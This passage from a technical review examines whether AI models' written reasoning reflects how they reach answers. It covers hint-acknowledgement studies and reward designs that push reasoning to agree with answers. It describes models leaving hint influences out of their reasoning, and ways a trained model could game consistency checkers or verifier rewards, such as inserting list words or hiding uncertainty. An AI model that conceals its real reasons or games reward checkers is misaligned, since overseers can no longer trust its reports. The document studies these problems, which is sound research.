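The test on unfamiliar puzzles had only 500 problems, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but the drop of almost eight points with the CIR reward is less likely to be. That reward also shortened the average reasoning from 1,890 tokens to 316, and a language-model judge rated only 31% of the steps as informative, compared with 52% under the label-only reward. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to put less useful information in its reasoning, so that after any cut it had to guess and its answer changed more easily.

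By contrast, the Stanford runs with a CIR reward produced a greater number of concrete steps. The difference may come from the models. On many tasks, the Stanford models wrote almost nothing useful under a label-only reward, whereas Gemma already wrote at length, so there was more text to lose. The two teams also used different tasks, and only the Stanford team gave the extra reward to wrong answers. So neither result will necessarily hold for another model.

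Yu and colleagues propose their own measure, CRoS, which shuffles the lines of the reasoning instead of removing any. CRoS is the log-probability of the original answer given the reasoning in order, minus its average log-probability given shuffled versions. Shuffling is meant to keep the information in each line but break the argument. Models trained with CRoS as a reward did best on unfamiliar puzzles, and their reasoning kept most of its length.

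Shuffling doesn't suit every kind of text. A radiology report that lists separate findings could fully determine the diagnosis in any order, but its CRoS score would be close to zero. Yu and colleagues calculate the probabilities with a frozen copy of the starting model, so the score measures whether the order of the text matters to that copy, which may differ from the model in training.

### Supportive text and used text

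Text supports the label if a reader could get the label from it, and the model uses the text if changing it would change the label. Either can be true without the other, so there are four combinations:

| | The model uses the text | The model doesn't use the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The text supports the label** | A reader can check the argument, and a mistake in it may well have affected the label. | A reader can check the argument but can't learn from it how the model chose the label. |
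| **The text doesn't support the label** | The text helps the model but not the reader, because it skips steps or uses a private meaning. | The text is decoration, and the label is only as trustworthy as its past accuracy. |

How much the top-right case matters depends on what the reader needs. If a mathematician can verify every line of a proof, it makes no difference how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish whether people can check a solution from whether it explains the model's reasoning. The case matters more to a hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on chest drains, because a convincing report about lung markings wouldn't reveal that.

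The bottom-left case is awkward for developers because a model that needs its text may lose accuracy if they train it to write something more readable, whereas changing decorative text should have little effect on accuracy. The pneumothorax report that served as a private cue for "absent" belongs in the bottom-left case, and so might reasoning that omits steps the model can do without writing them down.

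A model may also use only part of a text to reach its answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes models that could already give the right answer partway through their reasoning but kept deriving it, which the paper calls "reasoning theater". The later steps may be correct and helpful to a reader even though the model no longer needs them. An average such as CIR doesn't show where in the text the answer became settled.

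### Influences that the text leaves out

Even text that supports the label and helps the model reach it can omit something else that influenced the label. In the X-ray case, the model might use both its description of the lung and the absence of a chest drain, but mention only the lung. CIR would then be above zero, and SR could be 1.

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

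*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The share of hint-changed answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer text, and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts. If that gap is real, someone who sees only the final explanation will miss most of the acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same outputs gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

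Planted hints are artificial, but models seem to leave things out of their reasoning even without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistent behaviour on ordinary test questions, such as models using different lines of reasoning to justify the same answer to contradictory questions. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

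Rewarding CIR or SR doesn't necessarily make models more open about these influences. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, models trained with either reward acknowledged hints less often than the label-only model did. The CRoS reward made the model acknowledge hints more often, but also made it more likely to follow them. When a hint changed this model's answer, its reasoning still didn't acknowledge the hint about two thirds of the time.

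## Experiments that reward agreement between reasoning and answer

Several teams have trained models with the usual label reward plus a consistency reward, which the model gets when a checker finds that its text and label agree. They compared these models with ones trained on the label reward alone. The checkers range from a list of words to a slowly changing copy of the model in training. Disagreement between text and label usually fell where the teams measured it. Labels often became slightly more accurate too, but better agreement may not be the reason.

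### An entailment classifier

Cao and colleagues built a checker much smaller than GPT-5, using about 90,000 of the outputs that GPT-5 had judged in their audit. To test whether the reasoning and answer agree, the checker decides whether one passage implies another, a standard language task called entailment. The first passage is the question followed by the reasoning, and the second is a sentence such as "The final answer is: traffic cone".

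The checker is a version of ModernBERT, a compact network that classifies text but doesn't write any. Cao and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the outputs and tested it on the rest. During reinforcement learning its weights stay fixed, and the consistency reward is the probability it gives to "consistent", multiplied by a weight. The checker matched GPT-5's verdict 87% of the time, but its error rates varied a lot between tasks:

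| Task | Accuracy | Inconsistent outputs wrongly accepted | Consistent outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| spatial questions | 89% | 13% | 9% |
| mathematics | 81% | 24% | 14% |
| puzzles | 97% | 2% | 3% |

The error rates don't include GPT-5's own mistakes. They could also be higher for a model that has learned to exploit the checker, because the test outputs came from models trained without it.

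Cao and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then add the two:

A = α × (r_task − mean_task) / sd_task + β × (r_cons − mean_cons) / sd_cons

Here r_task is the reward for a right answer in the right format, and r_cons is the consistency reward. The means and standard deviations (sd) are computed over the group, as in ordinary GRPO, and α and β weight the two parts.

Adding the rewards first would give them a shared standard deviation, so whichever reward varied more within the group would dominate. Late in training most answers are right, and that reward is usually the one for consistency. Suppose that 15 of 16 answers are right. The checker gives 8 outputs a score of 1, including the one with the wrong answer, and gives the other 8 a score of 0. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the advantages are:

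| Output | Number | Rewards added first | Advantages calculated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, consistent | 7 | +1.13 | +0.76 |
| right, inconsistent | 8 | −0.88 | −0.24 |
| wrong, consistent | 1 | −0.88 | −3.37 |

If the rewards are added before the advantages are calculated, the wrong answer gets the same advantage as eight right ones. Calculating the advantages separately for each reward gives the rare wrong answer far more weight.

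The weight on the consistency reward cancels out in the formula, because halving every consistency score also halves the standard deviation and leaves the advantage almost unchanged. For the larger Qwen2.5 model's spatial training, Cao and colleagues switched the reward on after 200 steps with a weight of 0.3, halved the weight every 40 steps and stopped once it fell below 0.05. As the formula is written, this schedule mainly limits the reward to about 100 steps. They also set β to only 0.05 in that run, so a small effect on spatial questions is unsurprising.

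The inconsistency rates with the label-only reward and with the added consistency reward were as follows:

| Model | CVBench (spatial) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8% → 12.4% | 47.0% → 54.8% | 74.9% → 55.5% | 100% → 99.9% | 96.6% → 99.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6% → 8.6% | 10.8% → 9.7% | 16.1% → 15.3% | 30.2% → 5.0% | 16.5% → 5.3% |
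| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4% → 9.1% | 25.5% → 25.0% | 10.1% → 15.1% | 32.7% → 24.1% | 31.5% → 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% → 7.4% | 15.8% → 8.3% | 9.9% → 6.5% | 16.3% → 3.4% | 12.5% → 2.5% |

The clearest improvements were on puzzles with the two 7B models. Puzzles are also where the checker makes the fewest mistakes.

The reward failed in several cases. The 2B model's reasoning still almost never supported its answers on PuzzleVQA, and its inconsistency rate rose on MathVision and AlgoPuzzleVQA. A consistency reward provides little useful signal when the reasoning rarely reaches a conclusion. If every output in a group lacks a conclusion, the consistency scores will all be close to zero, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into advantages as large as those from real differences. The 3B model's inconsistency rate rose by half on MathVista. The checker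 may have contributed to this, because it accepts about a quarter of the contradictions on mathematics problems.

In the larger Qwen2.5 model's PuzzleVQA outputs, the reasoning text seems to have changed more than the answers. The share of outputs with a correct answer but reasoning that didn't support it fell from 12.9% to 2.9%, while overall accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

On MathVision, the same model mostly learned to write reasoning that agreed with wrong answers. The share of outputs that were consistent but wrong rose from 30% to 54%, while the share that were consistent and right rose from 9% to 15%. (This breakdown counts many more outputs as inconsistent before the change than the table above does.) About 23% of consistent outputs were right before the change and 22% after, so agreement did not become a better sign of a right answer. This fits the incentive, since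 the consistency reward doesn't depend on the answer being right.

Cao and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen2.5 model with the two rewards summed before computing the advantage. Inconsistency fell to about 1% or less on three of the five test sets, but accuracy was one to three points lower on all five than with separate advantages. On three of the five, accuracy was also lower than with the label-only reward.

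In another run, GPT-4o mini replaced the classifier for spatial questions. Inconsistency was slightly lower than with the classifier (6.0% compared with 7.4%), but so was accuracy (75.3% compared with 78.2%), and more outputs were consistently wrong. Cao and colleagues think GPT-4o mini may have drawn on its own knowledge when scoring agreement. This is plausible, but they compared the two on only one model and one dataset because of the cost.

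### The likelihood of the answer

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a slowly updated copy of the model in training, rather than a separate classifier, to measure how strongly the reasoning predicts the answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to watch first-person videos of someone partway through a task and pick the person's next action from several options. The training videos show kitchens, as does the easiest test level. The middle level has new kitchens and new people, and the hardest adds hobbies, recreation and work. After label-only training, the model watched a golf video, reasoned that the player should move the ball to the tee, and answered "hit ball with club".

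Only rollouts with correct answers can earn a bonus. The copy receives the question, the video and the reasoning, and the program calculates the average probability that the copy gives to the tokens of the rollout's answer. The program caps these values at 0.95 and sets a threshold at their mean across the group's correct rollouts, minus 0.01. Each correct rollout whose value reaches the threshold gets a bonus of 0.5.

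The cap at 0.95 prevents tiny differences in probability from deciding which rollouts earn the bonus. Suppose four correct rollouts have probabilities of 0.999, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.96. Without the cap, the threshold would be about 0.962, and only the first two would earn the bonus. A model could then gain reward by making its reasoning predict the answer with ever greater certainty, for example by repeating the answer. With the cap, all four values become 0.95 and all four rollouts earn the bonus.

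Every 10 steps, the copy's weights move 0.5% of the way towards those of the model in training. After 1,000 steps, about 61% of the copy would still come from the starting model. This may give some protection against private shorthand, because the copy would learn it slowly.

The copy also receives the video and may predict the answer from that alone. The proof by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, shows that an ideal scorer with access to the context would gain nothing from the text. The copy is far from ideal: the starting model got only 31% of the hardest questions right, so the reasoning can still affect its prediction. As the copy improves, the likelihood could become a weaker test of the reasoning.

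Chen and colleagues compared their method with several variants. The last column gives the share of outputs in which GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer.

| Training | Accuracy, easiest level | Accuracy, middle level | Accuracy, hardest level | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label only | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| label only, no drift penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
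| bonus proportional to likelihood | 56.6% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| bonus if the copy's new answer is right | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| full method | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

The full method raised consistency by 24.5 points and accuracy on the hardest level by 6.7 points, but it also removed the drift penalty. Removing that penalty alone raised consistency by 12.1 points and accuracy by 4.6, so the bonus accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and about a third of the gain in accuracy.

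Chen and colleagues argue that the drift penalty constrains the reasoning more than the answer because the reasoning is longer, so the answers improve while the reasoning stays close to what the model wrote before training. When they split the penalty into separate parts for reasoning and answer, consistency rose from 61.7% to 76.8%, which supports this explanation, but accuracy on the hardest level fell from 49.2% to 47.5%. The penalty isn't always harmful, since Guo and colleagues' radiology training collapsed without it.

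In the fourth variant, the copy writes a new answer from the model's reasoning, and the bonus depends on whether that answer is right. This variant produced the highest consistency but was slightly less accurate on every level than training with no bonus and no drift penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to randomness in the copy's new answers. The full method avoids this noise because the copy only scores an existing answer.

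The trained model also did better than the untrained one on six other sets of video questions. Those comparisons don't include a label-only model trained on the same data, so they can't show what the bonus contributed.

### Answering again after shuffling the options

A simpler test is whether the model's reasoning leads it to the same answer twice. ACRE, the method in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models*, uses this test. The model reasons about a multiple-choice question and answers it. The program then shuffles the options and has the model answer again, using the same picture or video and the same reasoning.

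The extra reward depends on both answers. Leaving out smaller rewards for format and length, the totals at the best settings are:

| First answer | Second answer | Label reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| right | wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wrong | the same wrong option | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| wrong | a different wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

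Changing a right answer after the shuffle lowers the reward by only 0.1. A wrong first answer still receives 0.9 if the same reasoning leads to the right one on the second attempt. So the extra reward depends mostly on whether the reasoning can produce a right answer at least once, and much less on whether the two attempts agree.

ACRE's reward for a right second answer gives some credit to sound reasoning that the label-only reward would penalise. Results from an earlier model, Video-R1-7B, help explain this design. On MMVU, a set of video questions, 18.4% of its outputs had right reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a right answer. In the CORA audit, by contrast, the answer was right more often than the reasoning.

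The ACRE researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All three learned from worked examples, and two were then trained on the same 9,200 questions, one with the label-only reward and the other with ACRE. In one diagnostic test, GPT-4o mini judged whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. In a second, the researchers shuffled the options and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

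| Training | Judged agreement, MathVista | Judged agreement, MMVU | Same answer after shuffle, MMVU | Same answer after shuffle, VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worked examples | 85.2% | 82.3% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| then label only | 81.3% | 79.7% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| then ACRE | 87.5% | 82.8% | 74.6% | 29.6% |

The judged agreement is the stronger evidence, because the reward didn't use that judge. Human experts also checked 50 outputs from each of the two datasets and found the same pattern. On MathVista, they judged 90% of ACRE's outputs consistent and 82% of the label-only model's, a difference of only four outputs.

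The shuffle test is close to the training reward, so an improvement on it is less surprising. It can also fail a model whose reasoning agrees with its answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C" and that option then moves to another letter, a model that follows the text will still pick C, which is now a different option. The ACRE paper attributes the very low rates after training on worked examples to endings like this. Part of the later gain may therefore come from naming the option in words, which is clearer but doesn't improve the argument.

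Average accuracy on three sets of video questions rose from 61.5% with the label-only reward to 63.7%, and on two sets of mathematics questions it rose from 58.3% to 59.8%. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. The researchers also used MMVU to compare reward settings, so that result may overstate the gain. But even the worst setting they tried reached 62.9%, above the 60.8% from the label-only reward.

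### Critiques of computer actions

*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies a consistency reward to critics, which are models that evaluate another model's work. An agent that operates a computer or phone proposes a step, such as clicking a button. The critic receives the task, the earlier steps and a screenshot, then writes a critique that ends with "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the step would help.

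After label-only training, the critic sometimes wrote a critique that supported the step and then gave the verdict "No". To catch such mismatches, a consistency check counts expressions in the critique from a positive list, such as "relevant" and "valid", and from a negative list, such as "incorrect" and "error". It labels the critique positive or negative according to which count is higher. If the counts are equal, Qwen3-8B reads the critique and supplies the label. The critique earns the consistency reward if its label matches the critic's own verdict.

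The total reward weights the right verdict at 0.9 and format and consistency at 0.05 each, so a wrong verdict can never outscore a right one. But when every response in a group has the right verdict and format, only consistency varies, so even its small weight produces a full-sized advantage.

With the consistency reward, the share of consistent outputs on 738 test cases rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, and mismatches fell from 70 to 3. Accuracy was 65.3% with the reward and 66.1% without it, a difference of six cases that could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues report 68.0% for their final critic, but they don't explain why this differs from the 65.3%.

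The consistency figure is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues measured it with the same function they had used as the reward. Word counts are also error-prone, since a sentence like "There is no error in this step" contains a negative expression but supports the step. A critic could earn the reward by adding a few words from the right list to a critique that argues the opposite. There is no evidence that the trained critic did this, but a human or a different model would have to read the critiques to rule it out.

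### Labels for defects in images

*MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to find defects in AI-generated pictures. The model analyzes the picture in prose, then fills in a record of whether the picture is normal and, if not, what is wrong. In one example, it describes a problem with a car's rear-view mirror in the text and marks an abnormal object in the record. The label has fields at three levels of detail, so both the text and the record can be partly right.

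A small language model judges whether the text and the record agree, and its verdict multiplies the whole reward:

R = r_c × (8r_0 + 4r_1 + 2r_2 + r_3)

Here r_c is 1 if the reasoning and the answer agree and 0 otherwise. The format score is r_0, and r_1, r_2 and r_3 score the labels from the broadest level to the most detailed. A contradictory output gets zero reward, even if every label is right.

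This gate differs from a simple product of label correctness and consistency because the format score doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. An output whose labels are well-formed but all wrong earns 8 of the 15 possible points if its text matches them. If all the labels in a group are wrong, the model still learns to write text that supports them, as it would if the two scores were added. Gating the format score on a correct label would avoid this, but it would give less help to a model that hasn't yet learned the format.

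Wang and colleagues also trained the model without the consistency reward. The table gives F1 scores on about 17,000 test pictures:

| Training | Any defect | Human anatomy | Animal anatomy | Objects | Interactions between elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with consistency reward | 0.700 | 0.731 | 0.616 | 0.348 | 0.409 |
| without consistency reward | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.618 | 0.339 | 0.410 |

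Most of the gain came from human anatomy, the most common type of defect, while two of the other types barely changed. A model trained only by imitation scored 0.707 at detecting any defect, slightly higher than the full method, but was worse at identifying animal, object and interaction defects. Wang and colleagues also say that explanations became more disorganised without the consistency reward, but they don't give an inconsistency rate, so the experiment is better evidence about the labels than about the explanations.

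### Checks between the fields of a legal judgment

A consistency reward can also compare labels with one another without using the text. *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. The model reads the facts of a case, writes four steps of reasoning, and then gives the applicable articles of law, the charge and the sentence. The consistency reward is the average of three scores.

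A naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, estimates the probability of each article given the facts. The score for facts and articles is the average of these probabilities over the articles the model cites. The probabilities add up to 1 across all articles, so the score for two cited articles is at most 0.5, even when both apply.

For articles and charges, a table gives each pair 2 points if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if the connection is indirect and 0 if there is none. The program takes each article's highest score among the predicted charges, averages these scores and divides by 2. For charges and sentences, it fits a bell curve to past sentences for the charge, and the score is the curve's height at the predicted sentence divided by its maximum height.

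In a hypothetical theft case, the cited article has a probability of 0.7 and directly governs the charge, and the sentence is one standard deviation above the average for theft. The three scores are 0.7, 1 and about 0.61, so the consistency reward is 0.77, and it would be the same if the reasoning argued for acquittal.

A separate reward applies to the text, but it depends only on whether each of the four steps is present and long enough. The consistency scores also affect how strongly training reinforces particular parts of the text. For example, if the charge fits the article, the words in the step about the charge can get a larger update, regardless of their content.

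Kang and colleagues describe their scores as proxies that don't capture why the facts satisfy a law. In a blind study, three legal experts rated the reasoning steps in 800 test cases, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72 with the proxies. So models that choose compatible articles, charges and sentences also tend to reason better. That correlation could weaken with longer training on the proxies, because a model can improve the fields without improving its reasoning.

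These checks are still useful. A charge that doesn't fit the cited law is a fault even if no one reads the explanation, and it can be detected with a table, without a language model. In the X-ray example, a similar check could flag a record that lists pneumothorax as "absent" and its size as "large", but it would miss a report that contradicts both fields.

### Costs and blind spots

The methods differ in what they give the checker and how much work they add to training:

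| Checker | What it receives | Extra work | Faulty output it could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment classifier | question, reasoning, answer | collecting labelled outputs, then one pass through a small network per rollout | a stated conclusion with no argument |
| slow copy of the model | question, video, reasoning, answer | one pass through the copy per right rollout | reasoning that adds nothing to what the video shows |
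| same model after a shuffle | picture or video, shuffled question, reasoning | a second answer per rollout | the same |
| small language model | reasoning and defect labels | one judgment per rollout | a description of a defect that isn't there |
| word lists, then Qwen3-8B | critique | almost none unless the counts are equal | a contradictory critique with the right words |
| statistics on legal fields | facts, articles, charge, sentence | almost none | any text at all |

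The entailment classifier requires the most work before training, because GPT-5 first had to judge the outputs the classifier learned from. After that, it is fast enough to run on every rollout. It doesn't receive the picture, but it does receive the question and could in principle work out some answers from that.

In ACRE, the second answer raised computing time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours, for a training set of 4,600 video questions. The increase is modest because the model doesn't write its reasoning again. The slow copy may add less overhead than it seems to, since ordinary GRPO with a drift penalty already keeps a reference copy and runs it on the outputs.

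The shuffle works only for multiple-choice questions. For other questions, ACRE suggests rewording the question instead. An entailment classifier also works for open-ended answers, but a new kind of task would probably need new labelled examples.

None of these consistency checks would detect the chest-drain shortcut if the X-ray model wrote a report that matched its label. A report of normal lung markings supports the label "absent" and makes it more likely, and the model would probably choose "absent" again after a shuffle.

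### Why labels sometimes become more accurate

A consistency reward can raise accuracy without making the text and label agree more often, because it also changes which groups of rollouts produce an update. Even a group whose answers are all right produces an update if its outputs differ in their consistency scores. The model therefore gets more training from the same questions, some of which may improve later answers.

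The largest accuracy gain in the CORA experiments can't be due to better agreement. The 2B model's accuracy on PuzzleVQA rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, although GPT-5 still judged 99.9% of its outputs inconsistent. The cause could be the extra updates or ordinary variation between training runs. Accuracy and consistency moved in the same direction in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and test set, but the size of one change was a poor predictor of the size of the other. On MathVista, for example, the same 2B model's inconsistency fell by 19 points while its accuracy rose by less than one.

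Other experiments made outputs more consistent without making the labels more accurate. Wu and colleagues almost eliminated measured disagreement but saw no gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues' most consistent variant was less accurate than a baseline trained with no bonus and no drift penalty. Their full method is the best evidence that rewarding agreement improves accuracy, because it was more consistent than that baseline and more accurate on all three levels, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. But this is only one comparison, and the bonus also brought extra updates, which could explain some of the gain.

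Shuffling the consistency scores at random among the rollouts in each group could separate the two effects. The extra rewards would have the same sizes but would no longer depend on whether each text agreed with its label. If accuracy rose as much as with the real scores, agreement wouldn't be the cause. The published comparisons don't include this control.

Whether better agreement improves accuracy also depends on whether the reasoning or the answer was right to begin with. If Video-R1-7B's answers had always followed its reasoning on MMVU, accuracy would have risen by about 16 points, because 18.4% of outputs had sound reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a right answer. The same change would have lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on PuzzleVQA by at least 9 points. It would have lost the 12.9% of outputs that had a right answer without supporting reasoning,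 and corrected at most the 3.6% that had a wrong answer the reasoning didn't support. Accuracy instead rose slightly under the consistency reward, so the model must have changed its reasoning to support answers it could already get right.

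## Experiments on judges and proof verifiers

A generative reward model reads one or more answers, writes a critique as free text and gives a verdict as a label. The verdict then serves as a reward for training another model. Developers use these models as judges where no program can check the answer, as with essays, advice and mathematical proofs. They often train the judge by rewarding verdicts that match human ones.

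A judge with bad reasons can do more damage than an X-ray model with a bad report, because a second model learns from its verdicts. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers mainly by favouring bulleted lists. If good answers in its test set usually contain lists, the judge will look accurate. But a model that trains on its verdicts will learn to write lists whether or not they help, and the judge's accuracy will then fall.

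In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three test sets. They used each judge to train a copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general tasks, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the scores of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

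The judges' critiques differed far more than their verdicts. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check each critique against a reference critique. Depending on the test set, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a critique that failed this check, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. The two judges also differ in size and training, so comparing them alone can't show that the poor critiques led to the collapse.

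### A proof verifier that can invent flaws

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof gets 0. For training data, the team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs.

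If s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's, the first version of the reward was

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here R_format is 1 if the output contains the required phrases and a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. The content of the analysis doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that gives it 0.5 receives the full reward even if its analysis misses this error and marks a valid induction step as wrong. Anyone who used that analysis to revise the proof would rewrite the valid step and leave the error in place.

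To prevent this, Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification, in which a second model rates the analysis. They trained this meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses, and multiplied its rating into the reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The rating is 0 if none of the listed flaws is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis contains inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit the flaws. The meta-verifier only has to check flaws already listed, which Shao and colleagues say is easier than finding them.

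The rating doesn't penalise omissions. Under the rules, an analysis that reports no flaws counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score term penalises missed errors. For the proof that deserves 0.5, the rewards are:

| Analysis | Score given | Score term | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| describes the real flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| describes the real flaw and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
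| describes only an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reports no flaws | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A verifier that can't locate a suspected minor error therefore does better by passing the proof than by guessing. Passing a fatally flawed proof earns no reward, but a verifier still gets the full reward if it finds only one of three fatal flaws and gives the proof 0.

With meta-verification, the average rating of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward, so they would also have risen if the verifier had only learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Ratings by mathematicians before and after the change would be better evidence, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

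They later used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses had given it, or a score of 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures. If every analysis missed a proof's errors, the proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

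### A reward for admitting errors

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find errors. So they made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta)

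In this formula, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and R_meta is the rating of the self-assessment. In the table below, the writer uses the correct format, and any flaws it reports are real unless otherwise noted.

| Verifier's score | Self-assessment | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reports the fatal flaws | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
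| 0 | calls the proof correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | reports the minor errors | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | calls the proof correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | recognises that the proof is correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1 | invents a fatal flaw | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw always gets a higher reward than hiding it, but a correct proof with a useless self-assessment still gets more than three times the reward of a fatally flawed proof with an honest one. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix flaws before answering.

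However, the reward depends on agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal error, a writer that reports the error and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that doesn't report it earns 1. The reward also doesn't account for uncertainty. A writer that assigns a 60% chance to its proof being correct and a 40% chance to it being fatally flawed earns more on average by calling it correct.

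For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof. These results are stronger evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 because humans graded them. But the model wasn't compared with a system trained without meta-verification, so it isn't clear how much meta-verification contributed.

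### Right verdicts on proofs for the wrong reasons

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) tested how often current models reject a bad proof without finding what is wrong with it. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral difficulty, and marked each error as fatal or easy to repair. Kong and colleagues scored each judge first on its verdict alone, and then on whether its explanation and the errors it located also matched the experts' analysis. The open model gpt-oss-120b made the second comparison, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

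The last column below is the share of correct rejections that failed the second test.

| Judge | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with adequate reasons | Correct rejections without adequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

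The stricter test lowered accuracy on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points across all 11 models in the study. Accuracy on valid proofs hardly changed, presumably because they contain no fatal error for a judge to locate. The failures include incomplete explanations as well as false ones, so at most 25% of GPT-5.5's correct rejections were based on invented flaws.

Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs but usually had good reasons for the ones it rejected. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many invalid proofs, but a quarter of those rejections lacked adequate reasons. Comparing the two on verdicts alone would therefore overstate GPT-5.5's lead, although it would still be well ahead if only rejections with adequate reasons counted.

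Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, with a reward for matching the experts' analyses. They used about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if all eight separate runs of the verifier accepted it. This system judged held-out proofs more accurately than GPT-5.5, with an F1 score of 82.1. But that score measures only the verdicts, and it reflects the repaired proofs and the eight runs as well as the reward.

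### Matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

A proof either contains a flaw or doesn't, but people can prefer one advertisement or essay to another for many reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, used human experts' stated reasons as the standard.

The test set comes from HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which experts chose between two answers and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points and dropped vague or conflicting remarks. The resulting set has 1,000 comparisons, with an average of 4.4 points each.

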